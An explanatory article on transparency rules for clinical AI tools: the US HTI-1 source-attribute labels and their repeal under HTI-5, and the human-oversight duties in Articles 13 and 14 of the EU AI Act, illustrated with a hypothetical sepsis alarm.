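HTI-1 came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which is part of the US health department. ONC certifies electronic health record software, and many hospitals and doctors must use certified software to avoid lower Medicare payments. From January 2025, suppliers of certified software had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they provided, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The California Attorney General (2026) compared the result to a nutrition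 label. For the sepsis alarm, some of the entries might read:

| Source attribute | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Early warning of sepsis in adults on general wards |
| Uses outside its scope | Children; patients in intensive care |
| Known risks and limits | Misses more cases during chemotherapy |
| Training data | Records from three city hospitals; few chemotherapy patients |
| Demographic data used as inputs | Age and sex |
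| External validation | Tested at one hospital that supplied no training data |
| Monitoring | Developer checks accuracy every year |

ONC argued in its *HTI-1 Final Rule* that this information would let clinical users assess algorithms for fairness, validity, effectiveness and safety. But software did not have to show it beside each prediction. Suppliers could display it directly, put it behind a menu or link to it, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

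A nurse who opened the label would learn about the chemotherapy problem if the developer knew of it and described it clearly. The label would not show that the lactate result was missing, because it describes the tool rather than the patient.

HTI-1 was also weaker for tools from other companies. ONC decided not to require health record software to indicate when such a tool's source attributes were unavailable, as Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* notes. A user who found no warning about chemotherapy might wrongly conclude there was no problem.

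Epic, Amazon and Google opposed the draft rule, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and developers complained about the amount of work and the short deadlines.

### The repeal

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the source attributes as part of a wider deregulation, HTI-5. HTI-5 would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven more. It drew over 6,400 public comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association supported some of the deregulation but asked ONC to keep the existing requirements for decision software.

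ONC conceded many other points in the final rule, published on 28 October 2026, which removed 14 criteria and left 39 unchanged. But the rule still abolished every source attribute requirement and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports. These changes take effect on 28 December 2026. Developers may continue to publish the labels, and hospitals may ask for them in contracts.

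ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care and that the work involved discouraged investment. It also said that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. But many decision tools in health records fall outside the FDA's device review, and Nonalgorithmic concludes that only the discrimination rule still applies to those. As adopted in 2024, that rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age. HTI-1 gave hospitals a standard place to look for some of this information, but they may now have to ask each supplier.

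The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion in total, or about $108 million a year, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). These figures cover the whole rule, so they do not show how much the labels cost. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) notes that ONC assumes developers will invest the savings in new technology rather than lower their prices.

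Hospitals and clinicians replied that the work of vetting AI would pass to them. This objection seems strong for facts that are the same everywhere. A developer can describe its training data once for all its customers, whereas each hospital may now have to negotiate for the same description. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get it or the staff to interpret it. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next proposal, HTI-6, which could appear before the end of 2026, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

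### Did anyone read the labels?

ONC based its claim about low use on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the source attributes. Developers wanted the requirement removed, so their reports are not neutral evidence. The reports are still plausible, since most people who saw links beside a language model's answers never opened one.

But the labels may have been useful even if clinicians rarely opened them during care. Suppose the sepsis tool raises 15 alarms in a nurse's shift and its label takes three minutes to read. Reading the label at every alarm would take 45 minutes. A sensible nurse would read it once, in training, and the number of openings per alarm would then be close to zero.

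The people most likely to use the labels may have been the hospital teams that buy, govern and check software, rather than staff at the bedside. Nonalgorithmic argues this, as did some of the public comments. If such a team read that the sepsis tool had learned from few chemotherapy patients, it could test the tool on the hospital's own records, lower the alarm threshold on the cancer ward or not use it there. The shivering man would then benefit even if his nurse had never seen the label.

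Developers' reports about clinicians do not show how often this happened. A count of hospitals that rejected, restricted or adjusted a tool because of its label would be better evidence. ONC's original case for the rule had a similar weakness, since it described what clinicians would be able to assess. According to Reed Smith, the office later cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility as a reason for removing the labels. That lack is a reason to doubt that the labels work, but we would also expect it if nobody had measured their effect in the rule's first year.

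Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and to keep records of the alerts that staff override. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the approval rate to 84%, so reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The figures do not show who was right in each case, but managers can see from them that the disagreement is large enough to investigate. They could not learn this from a description of the training data.

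### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. For the sepsis alarm, the software company would be the provider and the hospital would be the deployer.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. They must also describe foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must include the system's performance for particular groups and specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the training and testing data.

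On paper, Article 13 covers both input data and operating constraints. For the sepsis alarm, the instructions could specify that the tool needs a lactate result from the past six hours and that it misses more cases in patients undergoing chemotherapy. But Article 13 requires disclosure to the hospital, so the nurse would learn these facts only if the hospital passed them on or the nurse read the instructions.

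Article 14 concerns the people who supervise the system while it is in use. The provider must design it so that they can oversee it effectively, using measures built into the system or measures for the deployer to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
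- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

A nurse can hardly monitor the sepsis alarm for anomalies without knowing that the software filled in a missing lactate value. So there is a good argument that Article 14 would require the software to show that the value was missing. But the Article does not explicitly require a screen to display missing inputs, and a provider might argue that training and written instructions are enough.

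Few laws name a psychological bias, but making people aware of automation bias may do little to prevent it. Warnings about AI errors have had mixed results, and heatmaps did not clearly help clinicians in the 2023 trial of biased diagnosis software. The power to override is more concrete, but nurses might be reluctant to use it if they had to justify every override in writing, as Allegheny County's screeners did for high-risk labels.

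### When the EU duties apply

Providers were originally due to meet these requirements from 2 August 2026 for most stand-alone high-risk systems, and a year later for AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley.

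The amended Article 113 sets new dates for sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Articles 13 and 14 are in section 2, so they now apply as follows:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III | Biometrics, employment, education, migration, access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
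| AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I | Machinery, toys, medical devices, as listed in 2024 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the Act as passed in 2024, medical software that needs approval from an outside body counts as a high-risk product. That would put the sepsis alarm in the August 2028 group. Software for triaging emergency patients is on the Annex III list, so its provider would have to comply by December 2027.

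The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to specify how providers can comply, according to Data Protection Report (2026). Those standards could settle whether an instruction manual satisfies Article 14 or whether missing data must appear on the screen. Providers and deployers, including hospitals, already have a more general duty to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use these systems, which could include teaching nurses what the sepsis alarm tends to miss.

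### Documentation and the moment of decision

The rules differ in whom they inform and when:

| | FDA exemption | HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | AI Act, Article 13 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | Health professional | Users of the health record software | Hospital | Staff assigned to oversee the system |
| When | With the recommendation, or in the labelling | Whenever they open the label | With the system | While the system is in use |
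| What it concerns | The system and the present case | The system | The system | The system, and its operation in the present case |
| Would the nurse learn about chemotherapy? | Yes, but a sepsis alarm probably isn't eligible | Yes, on opening a complete label | Only if the hospital passes it on | Probably, through training or the display |
| Would the nurse learn about the missing lactate? | Yes, with the same proviso | No | No | Perhaps, depending on the design |

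Even where showing a tool's inputs and limits helps nurses detect errors, a nurse has no reason to look at them if no alarm goes off. An alarm draws attention to the tool, and a link beside it might lead someone to the label. When the tool misses a case, there may be no recommendation on the screen for the nurse to question. A display of missing inputs would therefore have to appear somewhere the nurse already looks, such as the ward's patient list.

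The software could also apply the general documentation to the individual patient. The developer knows that the tool misses more cases during chemotherapy, and the health record shows that this man is having it. The software could use both facts to mark him on the ward list as "sepsis alarm unreliable: chemotherapy, no lactate result". The nurse would then not have to remember a label read months earlier or notice an empty field at night.

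If a third of the patients on the ward had such a mark, nurses might stop noticing it, and extra blood tests for all the marked patients would take staff away from others. The hospital would have to check that the tool missed more cases among marked patients and that nurses who saw the mark found more of those cases.
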